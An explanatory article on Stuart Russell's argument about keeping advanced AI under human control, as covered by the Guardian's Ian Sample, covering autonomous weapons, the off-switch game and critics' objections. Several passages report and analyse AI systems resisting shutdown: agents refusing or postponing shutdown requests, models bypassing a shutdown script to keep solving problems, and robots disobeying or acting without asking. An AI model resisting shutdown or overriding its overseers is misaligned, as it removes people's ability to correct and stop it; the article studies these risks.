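# Ian Sample's reporting on Stuart Russell and keeping advanced AI under human control

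## Ian Sample, Stuart Russell and what the Guardian published

Ian Sample is the science editor of the British newspaper the Guardian. Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that researchers are building artificial intelligence (AI) in a way that could make people lose control of it. He made that argument for general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, published on 8 October 2019. Sample interviewed him about the book for the Guardian's Science Weekly podcast on 18 October and reviewed it on 24 October. In November 2017, Sample had reported on Russell's narrower campaign to ban weapons that pick their own targets. This account relies on independent descriptions of the articles and on the Guardian's published summary of the podcast episode.

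The Guardian interviewed Russell again in October 2021, ahead of his Reith Lectures (the BBC's annual series of radio talks). Nicola Davis, not Sample, wrote that interview. Her title in the episode notes to the Guardian's *Science Weekly* is science correspondent.

Sample's background is more in science journalism than in computing. According to his contributor page at National Observer, a Canadian news site, he has a PhD in biomedical materials and worked as a journal editor at the Institute of Physics and as a journalist at New Scientist before joining the Guardian in 2003.

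Russell is a central figure in the field he criticises. He and Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities have used. Dihal's review of *Human Compatible* for Physics Today, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (2020), dates the textbook to 1995 and credits Russell with pioneering inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, a technique in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI's announcement of the book, *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), describes it as his explanation of why he has come to see his own discipline as an existential threat to humanity.

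The "problem of control" in the book's subtitle, usually called the control problem, is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Machines can beat people at many single tasks without raising this problem. Danny Fortson, who interviewed Russell for The Times of London, described a contest in which a program and five experienced lawyers looked for loopholes in contracts. The program found 94% of them in 26 seconds, while the lawyers found 85% and took 92 minutes on average. But the program was useless for anything else. General-purpose AI could do the whole range of tasks that people can do, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all of them. Russell told Fortson it was "completely false" that the narrow systems of 2019 had no connection with general-purpose AI, because he said Google had set out to build human-level AI from the start and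 used its search engine to pay for the work.

### Killer robots, November 2017

Sample's 2017 report ran under the headline "Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists". Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' record of diplomacy in November 2017, credits the article to him and dates it 12 November, though the Guardian's web address for it has the 13th. The report was prompted by a week of talks in Geneva among 86 countries under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. On the opening day Russell screened *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, at an event the campaign held alongside the talks.

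The weapons at issue select and attack targets with no further human decision once somebody has switched them on. Russell (2022), in an essay on his years of campaigning, compares them to a chess program. People write the program but do not choose its moves, and it very soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. Such a weapon calculates, without malice or self-awareness, from what its camera picks up after the operator has released it.

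Ladkin (2017) linked to Sample's article in *Killer Robots*, a message sent to a mailing list on system safety before nine o'clock on the Monday morning, and described the aim as a ban like the Biological Weapons Convention. Ladkin accepted Russell's point that the film only adapted existing technology, but added, "Minus the reliability, of course." He also remembered Russell musing, thirty years earlier, about becoming a politician instead of an academic. James Madison University's *Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists* (2017) summarised the article in one sentence under the same headline, without naming Sample or the Guardian. According to the summary, military drones had long flown by remote control, and armed drones that could find and strike a target without deferring to a human controller were now within reach.

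*Slaughterbots* has two storylines. In one, the head of a fictional arms company demonstrates on stage a tiny drone with face recognition, which blows open a mannequin's skull. In the other, unknown attackers use the drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Russell appears near the end and says the film shows "the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have" (quoted by the news site Common Dreams). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, paid for the film, but Crowder (2017), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called Russell the prime mover.

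Russell's case rested on how many weapons could be launched at once. He reckoned that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. Nobody has to supervise each one, so the container's owner can launch them all together. That makes them a cheap weapon of mass destruction. They are also selective, because the owner could program a swarm to kill every man of fighting age in a city, or every member of an ethnic group. He came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by focusing on robots that hit civilians by accident.

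Russell also wanted newspapers to stop illustrating autonomous weapons with the Terminator, the humanoid killing machine of the Hollywood films. He thought these pictures misled the public by making the weapons look like science fiction and by suggesting that the danger lay in a machine waking up and hating people. After the film came out, he writes, stills from it gradually began to replace the Terminators. The diplomats were harder to persuade. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction when such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

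Better-informed sceptics had other objections. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, answered in December 2017 that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or snare small drones, and that chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. He also argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists from making crude versions. Russell and three co-authors replied the next month that mass killing with such weapons remained plausible and that the history of arms control counted against Scharre's pessimism about bans. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre tested one piece of the scenario by setting off a three-gram charge against a model head, and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. According to Fortson, Russell says the Swiss defence department built its own slaughterbot, which is a bigger claim than that it tested a charge.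 The test also did not address Scharre's doubts, which were about whether a swarm would get through.

The Guardian also published an opposing view. Wareham's list of press coverage includes the paper's 15 November opinion article by the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, who explained why he did not support the campaign even though he was a pacifist. By the end of the week, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had backed a ban, bringing the number of countries in favour to 22, while the United States, Britain, Russia and Israel opposed any binding measure. Wareham credits the film with a central part in generating the coverage. No treaty followed, and in 2022 Russell still described the effort as at a standstill.

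The drones in the film don't need to be smarter than the people who launch them. They are frightening because they do exactly what their owners want. Russell's 2019 book addresses a different worry from his weapons campaign. This is the control problem, in which a machine pursues something its owners do not want and is too capable for them to stop.

### The podcast and the review, October 2019

Sample's podcast interview came out ten days after the book. The Guardian's summary, *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking about superintelligent AI* (2019), introduces Russell as the man who literally wrote the book on AI in 1995, when the coming decades looked much less threatening to him. It describes *Human Compatible* as a warning of a future in which machines outsmart people. It briefly mentions the history behind that warning, then turns to a practical question: "what can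 we do to make sure these machines benefit humankind?" The question more or less presupposes that such machines will arrive, whereas a sceptic would have started with whether they will. The summary is thin evidence of how Sample conducted the conversation, but it does show how the Guardian pitched it to listeners.

At least one listener went on to read Russell's book. In *Human compatible book review*, Lovelace (2021), a data scientist who builds software for planning cycle networks, recalls first encountering Russell's ideas in this episode. Lovelace had read no other book on the subject and gave this one five out of five. The review focuses on humility, the idea that a machine should try to do what somebody asks, but go carefully and check when it has doubts. Lovelace was not wholly reassured, and listed rogue researchers and persuasive machines among the dangers that would remain even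 if everybody adopted Russell's principles. One enthusiastic review is little evidence of how the podcast's wider audience responded. Sample has continued to cover AI, and the Guardian notes that in September 2026 he presented a live episode of the podcast on how it is reshaping people's minds.

In an interview, the scientist can argue at length and the journalist can challenge the argument. In Fortson's article, for example, Fortson objected that a vastly superior machine would hardly be content to go on working for us, and Russell answered that it was a mistake to expect machines to treat people as people have treated lesser species. Readers can then judge between the two. But the views in an interview are those of the person answering, so the podcast doesn't show whether Sample agreed with Russell.

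A news report gives the scientist less protection. Dihal retells a story from Russell's book about a World Economic Forum meeting where somebody asked Russell when superintelligence might arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetime, and stressed that this was off the record. Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph published an article illustrated with Terminators. It presented his loose guess as a professor's forecast and left out the conditions he had attached. By the time he spoke to Fortson, Russell was refusing interviews unless the journalist promised not to use a picture of a Terminator. Fortson admitted at the end of his piece that his own newspaper had just printed one beside a review of the book.

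Sample gives his own opinion only in the review. He called the book "convincing" and "the most important book on AI this year", and found it "wry and witty". "Convincing" matters most here, because it applies to the argument as well as the writing. But this is an experienced science journalist's judgement of a book for general readers, not a specialist's finding that Russell's remedy would work.

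### How other reviewers judged the book

Most of the press liked *Human Compatible*, and Sample liked it more than most. Richard Waters, in the Financial Times on 18 October, praised its "bracing intellectual rigour". James McConnachie was less enthusiastic in The Times on 6 October. He found the book fascinating and significant but "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", with technical parts that were too hard and philosophical parts that were too easy. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, rejected its premise in Nature on 2 October, writing that Russell "fails to convince" that a second intelligent species will ever arrive.

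The reviews do not quite divide into persuaded journalists and unpersuaded academics. Gilbey (2019), a teacher of computer science at Aberystwyth University, called the book timely and vivid and its position "a well-argued middle ground" in a Times Higher Education review also titled *Human Compatible*, but added that building reliably benevolent machines would remain a profound challenge far into the future. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) argued that, whatever its contents, the book mattered as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Leslie could have accepted that point about Russell's standing without changing his mind about superintelligence.

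Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on the stories people tell about AI, admired the prose and thought the explanations were among the clearest available, but objected to the focus on superintelligence. Dihal argued that algorithmic injustice, threats to privacy and computing's energy use were already problems, and that catastrophic global warming or a world war was more likely than superintelligence within our children's lifetime. Russell had asked for a few bright people to start work on the risk from superintelligence, and Dihal accepted this as long as it was only a few.

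## Why a machine with a fixed goal could escape control

The argument that Sample found convincing starts with how AI researchers define success. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the definition to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. In the 1940s and 1950s, the first AI researchers applied this idea to machines, calling a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions were likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell calls this the standard model. A route planner, for example, is given a quantity to minimise, such as travel time, and searches for the route with the lowest total. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward, which is a number that rises when it does well, and learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. Russell accepts some of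 the blame for the standard model. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation with the Harvard psychologist, he pointed out that the first three editions of his own textbook taught AI this way.

### From a good objective to a bad outcome

In Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, a 2020 interview by the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell imagined people asking a very capable machine to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. A human engineer would take for granted that people also want other things, such as staying alive, but the machine has only its objective. Because human economic activity produces the carbon dioxide, the simplest solution is to get rid of the humans. If somebody adds a rule against killing people, the machine runs a decades-long social media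 campaign that convinces people that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out.

Russell's argument depends on two premises. The first is that the machine treats its objective as complete, so it gives no weight to anything the objective omits. The second is that people cannot write down everything they care about, however long they make the list. He illustrated the second for Pinker with the colour of the sky. Lists of human values leave it out because nobody has ever had to choose it, but plenty of people would be upset if someone turned the sky orange with pink stripes.

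The omissions do so much damage because an optimising machine will keep changing something outside its objective, typically to an extreme, if doing so brings even a small gain on something inside it. A route planner that counted only minutes would have no reason to choose a slower speed over a faster one.

Pinker objected that nobody builds machines with one goal, since even a car has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring, because any set of goals adds up to a single ranking of possible futures, and the trouble comes when that ranking differs from the one people would give. His logic is sound, but he also conceded that adding more of what people care about reduces the risk. Pinker's car is therefore safer than the climate controller, though not provably safe.

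The argument also assumes that the machine is capable enough, and has enough access to the world, to carry out its plan. A weak machine with a bad objective does little harm in a laboratory, but a stronger one finds solutions that its designers never thought to forbid. It doesn't need a body to affect the world. Russell remarked to Carroll that Hitler changed the world mostly with words.

Pinker thought engineers would step in well before this point, because only a fool would put an untested system in charge of the planet's infrastructure. Russell replied that testing misses faults even in simple devices. Intel tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still shipped it with a fault that made some calculations wrong. To test the climate machine properly, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the machine might use it.

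He also recalled an exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, who had said that people would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked about click-through, or how often users click on what an algorithm shows them. LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. The story is good evidence that competent companies deploy bad objectives on a huge scale. But Facebook replaced this one, so the story doesn't support Russell's final and most alarming claim, that people could lose the power to make such corrections.

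### Why the machine would resist being switched off

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, Russell writes that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of people trying to turn it off and taken steps to prevent it. He compares the common suggestion that people could just turn the machine off to the idea of beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world champion at the board game Go, by just putting stones on the right squares.

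The objective itself gives the machine a reason to resist being switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a coffee robot has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that somebody switches it off first. Its overall chance is 81%. If it can block the switch and cut that 10% to 2%, its chance rises to about 88%. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee will therefore block the switch, unless doing so would hurt its chances more than help them. The calculation ignores the possibility that the person had a good reason to switch it off. The climate machine would do the same calculation but have far more ways to act on the result.

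In Russell's account, people give the machine the fatal objective themselves, so it doesn't have to become conscious, invent its own goals, hate anyone or fear death. LeCun had argued that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answers that staying switched on becomes a subgoal of almost any objective, even if nobody intended it.

Pinker called this a fallacy and offered two counterexamples. An iPhone does nothing to stop its owner dropping it in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because evolution has shaped it to protect the colony. Neither example weakens Russell's argument much. The phone can't make plans, so it lacks the capability his argument assumes. The bee dies because its death serves its goal, which is what Russell would predict of a machine that valued survival only as a means to its goal.

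Thorstad (2026) makes a better criticism in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical paper on whether people could shut down a dangerous AI. Thorstad accepts that survival helps with a wide range of goals. But a machine may have several goals at once, and respect for human preferences could be among them. The conclusion that it will resist shutdown therefore requires a further premise about what all its goals are and how much each one weighs. Also, in the worrying cases, carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would prevent a machine from achieving many of the goals it might have. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is going wrong, and a machine that cared about people would take it into account.

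Russell would agree with much of this, since his own remedy relies on machines that learn from a person's wish to switch them off. He and his colleagues formalized this idea in a model called the off-switch game. His argument about resistance applies to machines with a fixed objective that leaves people out. It can't establish whether companies actually build such machines.

### Would an intelligent machine know better?

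In his Nature review, David Leslie wrote that he "struggles to identify any intelligence" in another of the book's examples, a machine that asphyxiates humanity to deacidify the oceans. Pinker made the same complaint, that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences is obviously unintelligent. Russell suggested to Pinker that they stop using the word "intelligent". If it means behaving as people would wish, then an intelligent machine is safe by definition, but nobody has explained how to build one. The reply applies equally to Leslie, because the ocean machine would remove oxygen just as effectively if people called it stupid.

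The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a more interesting objection in her New York Times essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019). She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system, and that emotions, desires and a sense of self cannot easily be separated from the rest of it. If people ever built a generally intelligent machine, she thinks, its objectives would develop along with its other abilities as it took part in human society, rather than being inserted by anyone. Common sense, values and social judgement would temper the way it pursued them. She also doubts that such a machine would keep a computer's speed and precision. Human neurons do elaborate calculations, but people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell acknowledges that she can't prove any of this.

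Russell answered Mitchell and Pinker by name in the Mindscape interview. He saw no reason why the ability to make good decisions should lead a machine to benefit people rather than, say, Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone produces kindness towards humans. It is less convincing against Mitchell, whose machine would grow up among people and learn from them, and would have no comparable contact with krill.

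Mitchell's argument still assumes that a machine that learns human values will also adopt them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar assumption when he argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine might understand the problems perfectly well, but they would not count in its objective. He borrows the principle from the philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, a confidence trickster needs to know exactly what a victim wants, and uses that knowledge to rob them.

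A machine that knows what people want is not guaranteed to act on that knowledge, but it may still do so, and Thorstad gives Mitchell some support on this point. Modern AI systems learn general features of situations during training and apply what they have learned to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and it may learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way. Thorstad also compares such systems to his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. Whether training produces machines that behave this way is an empirical question.

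### What current models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven recent language models respond to a shutdown request while working as agents, which carry out computer tasks by issuing commands. The researchers took recorded work from three sources: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and real sessions between developers and a coding agent (SWE-chat). They cut each recording at a random point, inserted a request to shut down and recorded the model's response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to check the request's digital signature, which would show whether it came from the trusted operator. With 50 tasks from each source, six versions of the request and ten cutting points, there were 63,000 trials across the seven models.

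On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the software bugs, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. Rates varied widely between models: Qwen 3.8 27B, whose weights are public, failed to comply in 11.7% of the command-line trials, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of trials in each of the three settings. The team also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In other tests, they planted a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model read during its work, and the right response was to carry on.

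| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

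All the figures in the table are for the command-line tasks. They suggest that much of the apparent resistance is doubt about who is asking. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the requests it couldn't check and none of those it could. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones.

Doubt about whether a request is genuine does not explain every failure to comply. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had asked for a check and learned that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures there, the model put the task first. In one trial on the software bugs, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. This is the coffee robot's reasoning on a small scale, since Kimi delayed to complete its work and showed no sign of wanting to survive.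 But the models nearly always stopped, so they are not the pure optimisers of Russell's argument, which would have carried on whenever that helped the task.

In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the postpone option, which was scored as non-compliance. Another AI model sorted the stated reasons, which may not be the real causes. The models may also have behaved better because they recognised a test. Two other models rated how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations. Their average scores were about 0.95 and above for the bug-fixing and command-line transcripts, and 0.79 for the developers' sessions, close to the 0.81 they gave to transcripts from real use.

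More seriously for Russell's argument, the trials start only when the request arrives. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant. The tests also cover only goals the models received in their instructions, not goals they might have picked up in training.

An earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues did give models a chance to interfere with the shutdown. By Thorstad's account, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models bypassed the script and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing them to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction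 overrode all others cut its rate to 2%. Thorstad adds that a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how they should shut down. He thinks the experiment is little guide to catastrophes, since nothing in it could cause serious harm. It does show that capable models can work around a shutdown to finish a job when nobody has told them not to.

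### Why start now

Sample's podcast episode was billed as explaining why now was the time to start thinking about superintelligence. Russell's case for starting now does not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. He told Carroll in 2020 that he expected AI with human-level abilities towards the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. He also said that about half a dozen major breakthroughs had to come first. In *If We Succeed* he quoted a 1977 guess by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years, and said that this remained true.

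Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or how long it will take to learn how to control it. If the safety work takes 30 years and the machines are 50 years away, researchers could wait at most 20 years, but they don't know either number. They might waste some effort if they start too early, but people could lose control for good if they start too late. Russell compares the situation to finding a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. People would not wait until 2068 to start building a defence, because they couldn't say in advance how long it would take.

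The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thinks the comparison is wrong because companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He likens this to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe there.

Pinker feared that clever people would spend their time on exotic scenarios instead of climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If any risk of extinction, however small, justifies any amount of work, he asked, should people also prepare for the evolution of toxic killer gerbils? Russell answered that nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils. Pinker is right that multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on that calculation. It requires only that the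 risk is more than negligible and that people can do some useful work on it. It doesn't settle how many people should do that work.

Russell told Pinker that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected some early warnings, and thought people would then either find a way to make the technology provably safe or very strongly restrict its further development. But he insisted that people could not have that discussion without talking about how the machines might fail.

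## How provably beneficial AI is meant to work

Russell proposes building machines that do not know exactly what they are supposed to achieve. In *Human Compatible*, he gives three principles for designing them. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, by which he means everything people care about, including the far future. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. And it should learn about them from human behaviour, including what people choose, what they say and when they try to switch the machine off. He calls the goal provably beneficial AI, meaning machines that researchers can prove mathematically will benefit people, given stated assumptions.

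A machine built this way would take a request to cut carbon dioxide as good evidence that people want less of it, but would not conclude that this is all they want. It would therefore have a reason to check with people before doing anything drastic to the oceans or the birth rate.

### Learning what people want

A machine that infers people's goals by inverse reinforcement learning, the technique Russell pioneered, needs a set of candidate preferences, a starting probability for each, and a model of how people act on their preferences. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that a passenger prefers window seats and a 50% probability that they prefer aisle seats, and its model has passengers picking the kind they prefer nine times out of ten. After the passenger chooses one window seat, the probability that they prefer windows rises to 90%. After they choose a second, it rises to about 99%.

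The machine has to allow for human mistakes when it infers what people want. If it assumed that people always chose perfectly, it would conclude that a chess player who blundered away a queen had wanted to lose it. But allowing for mistakes requires a guess about human psychology, and a bad guess can lead the machine to the wrong conclusion however much behaviour it observes.

People can also teach a machine deliberately, and the machine can ask them questions. Researchers model this as an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows at the start what the reward depends on. The machine scores well only if the person's real goal is achieved, so it benefits from watching the person, asking questions and accepting corrections.

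Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, propose assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the dominant way to finish training a chatbot. In that method, people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely, so a model can do well by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, it would gain nothing by fooling the person, because its score doesn't depend on the person's opinion of the result.

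### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and one other colleague, applied the idea to a robot with an off switch. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can also switch itself off, or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch. The action is worth some amount U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only a probability for each possible value of U, and its goal is the best possible outcome for the person.

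Acting at once yields the average value of U, written E[U], and switching off yields 0. If the robot defers to a person who judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so deferring yields E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never lower than E[U], because replacing negative values with 0 can't reduce an average, and never lower than 0, because no negative values are left.

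Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4:

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a person who errs 20% of the time | +8 | -2 | 4 |

If the person errs with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 - e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 10(1 - e) - 0.4 × 10e = 6 - 10e. Acting yields 2, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.4. That threshold equals the robot's own chance of doing harm by acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

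A robot that is certain U is +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 - 10e by waiting, so it gains nothing by deferring and loses if the person might err. A robot that is 99% sure would defer only to somebody who erred less than 1% of the time. A machine with a fixed objective is always like the certain robot, because it has no doubt about its objective for the person to resolve.

The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a person who errs less when more is at stake, and who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(-U/β)), where U is the action's value to the person and a higher β means a more erratic person. With β at 5, the person makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the stake is 10, and about 45% of the time when it is 1. As with a constant error rate, the robot stops deferring if it is confident enough and the person is erratic enough.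 In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not have a big red off switch within the toddler's reach.

The result also depends on the robot treating the person's choice as evidence about U. If only lightning could trip the switch, the robot would gain nothing by leaving it enabled, because a lightning strike provides no such evidence.

In the team's simulations, a robot with more doubt than the evidence justified was easier to correct but less useful. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible.

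### What the proof assumes

The proof behind "provably beneficial" is conditional. A machine has no reason to disable its off switch if it is trying to do what is best for a person, is appropriately uncertain about what that is, and can consult the person with no downside. The person must also choose well. Readers can check the mathematics by hand, so the main disagreement is about whether these conditions will hold.

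The largest assumption behind the off-switch result is that the machine is already trying to optimise a person's utility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that allow people to change them, raises this objection and calls creating such a machine "a difficult open problem". The proof gives a good reason to want such a machine, but it doesn't show engineers how to train one.

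Other conditions concern what the person and the machine know. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine playing an assistance game will shut down when an attentive person would want it to, provided several conditions hold. For example, the machine must know what the person has observed, and the person must never ask for a shutdown when carrying on would be better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes the original assumptions by working out the robot's choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed particular patterns of error, which the paper describes as typically unrealistic.

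Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also pointed out that their robot makes a single decision and can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn about U, and then decide for itself.

The off-switch game also has only one person in it. When Noema magazine raised the problem of conflicting values and cultures, Russell replied that it was "far from impossible to handle". His example, in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, was a machine that maximises the sum of everybody's utilities. But adding utilities requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which the game doesn't provide.

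A machine may not need to be unsure of its goal to accept shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for a machine with no preference between running for a long time and for a short time.

### When the machine thinks it knows better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued against blind obedience in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. They studied a robot that learns a person's preferences from orders and may disobey them. They proved that, with a correct model of the person, this robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order. It does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, and the whole gain comes from disobeying. In their simulations,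 the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best available action.

That is fine as long as the robot's model is right. The simulated person cared about ten features of each action. When the robot's model left some of them out, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot will ignore even its first order if none of the preferences it considers possible could make that order the best choice. For example, a robot whose model doesn't include the colour of the sky might not be able to make sense of an order to stop turning the sky orange.

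Milli and colleagues suggested giving robots more features than they seem to need. They also proposed that a robot obey every order at first (the first ten in their simulations) while checking whether its own model would have led it to obey. If the model would often have led it to disobey, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found that check inadequate. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier name for assistance games.) A robot that can't tell two actions apart could pass the check by predicting the person's orders perfectly, then keep choosing the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore the order to do so.

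Carey's main example is a programming mistake. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or -50 to the person, and a safe one is worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a sign error makes the machine calculate that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The machine is still properly uncertain which, but both values are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. The sign is wrong and the action is harmful in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, the loss from these is 2.5, more than the 2 the person can gain at best.

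An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine's model includes no case in which stopping would be better. Hard-coding the machine to stop on command raises the average to 0.9, but the problem comes back if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey tried rewarding the machine for shutting down, but then it shut down even when nothing was wrong. Setting the reward to exactly what the machine would lose by stopping worked only if avoiding the switch had some downside for the machine. The machine still avoided the switch if doing so brought even a small benefit, such as freeing the switch's parts for another use.

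Carey objected that the theorem provides an off switch only when the rest of the design is right, whereas people want one for when everything else has failed. Making the machine uncertain about more things might also account for programming errors, but Carey argued that a machine couldn't feasibly reason about every possible world and set of values. Carey instead proposed a small, separate shutdown module, with code simple enough for engineers to verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. Carey thought such a design was feasible within an assistance game but did not supply one.

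*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Disobedience is useful if the machine's model is right but dangerous if it is wrong, and the person trying to shut the machine down may be unable to tell which is the case. Carey's argument is therefore stronger where mistakes would be irreversible. Milli and colleagues largely agreed, since they too wanted robots to err on the side of obedience for the time being.

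### When the machine really does know more

In the original game the person knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. Russell was again among the authors. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, but only the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

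| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average value of running it is -1, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is 2. The average over all four cases is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, partly because it gains the +3 that a sensible person would have turned down. So a machine that shares a person's goals can have a reason to act without asking, even when that person is perfectly rational.

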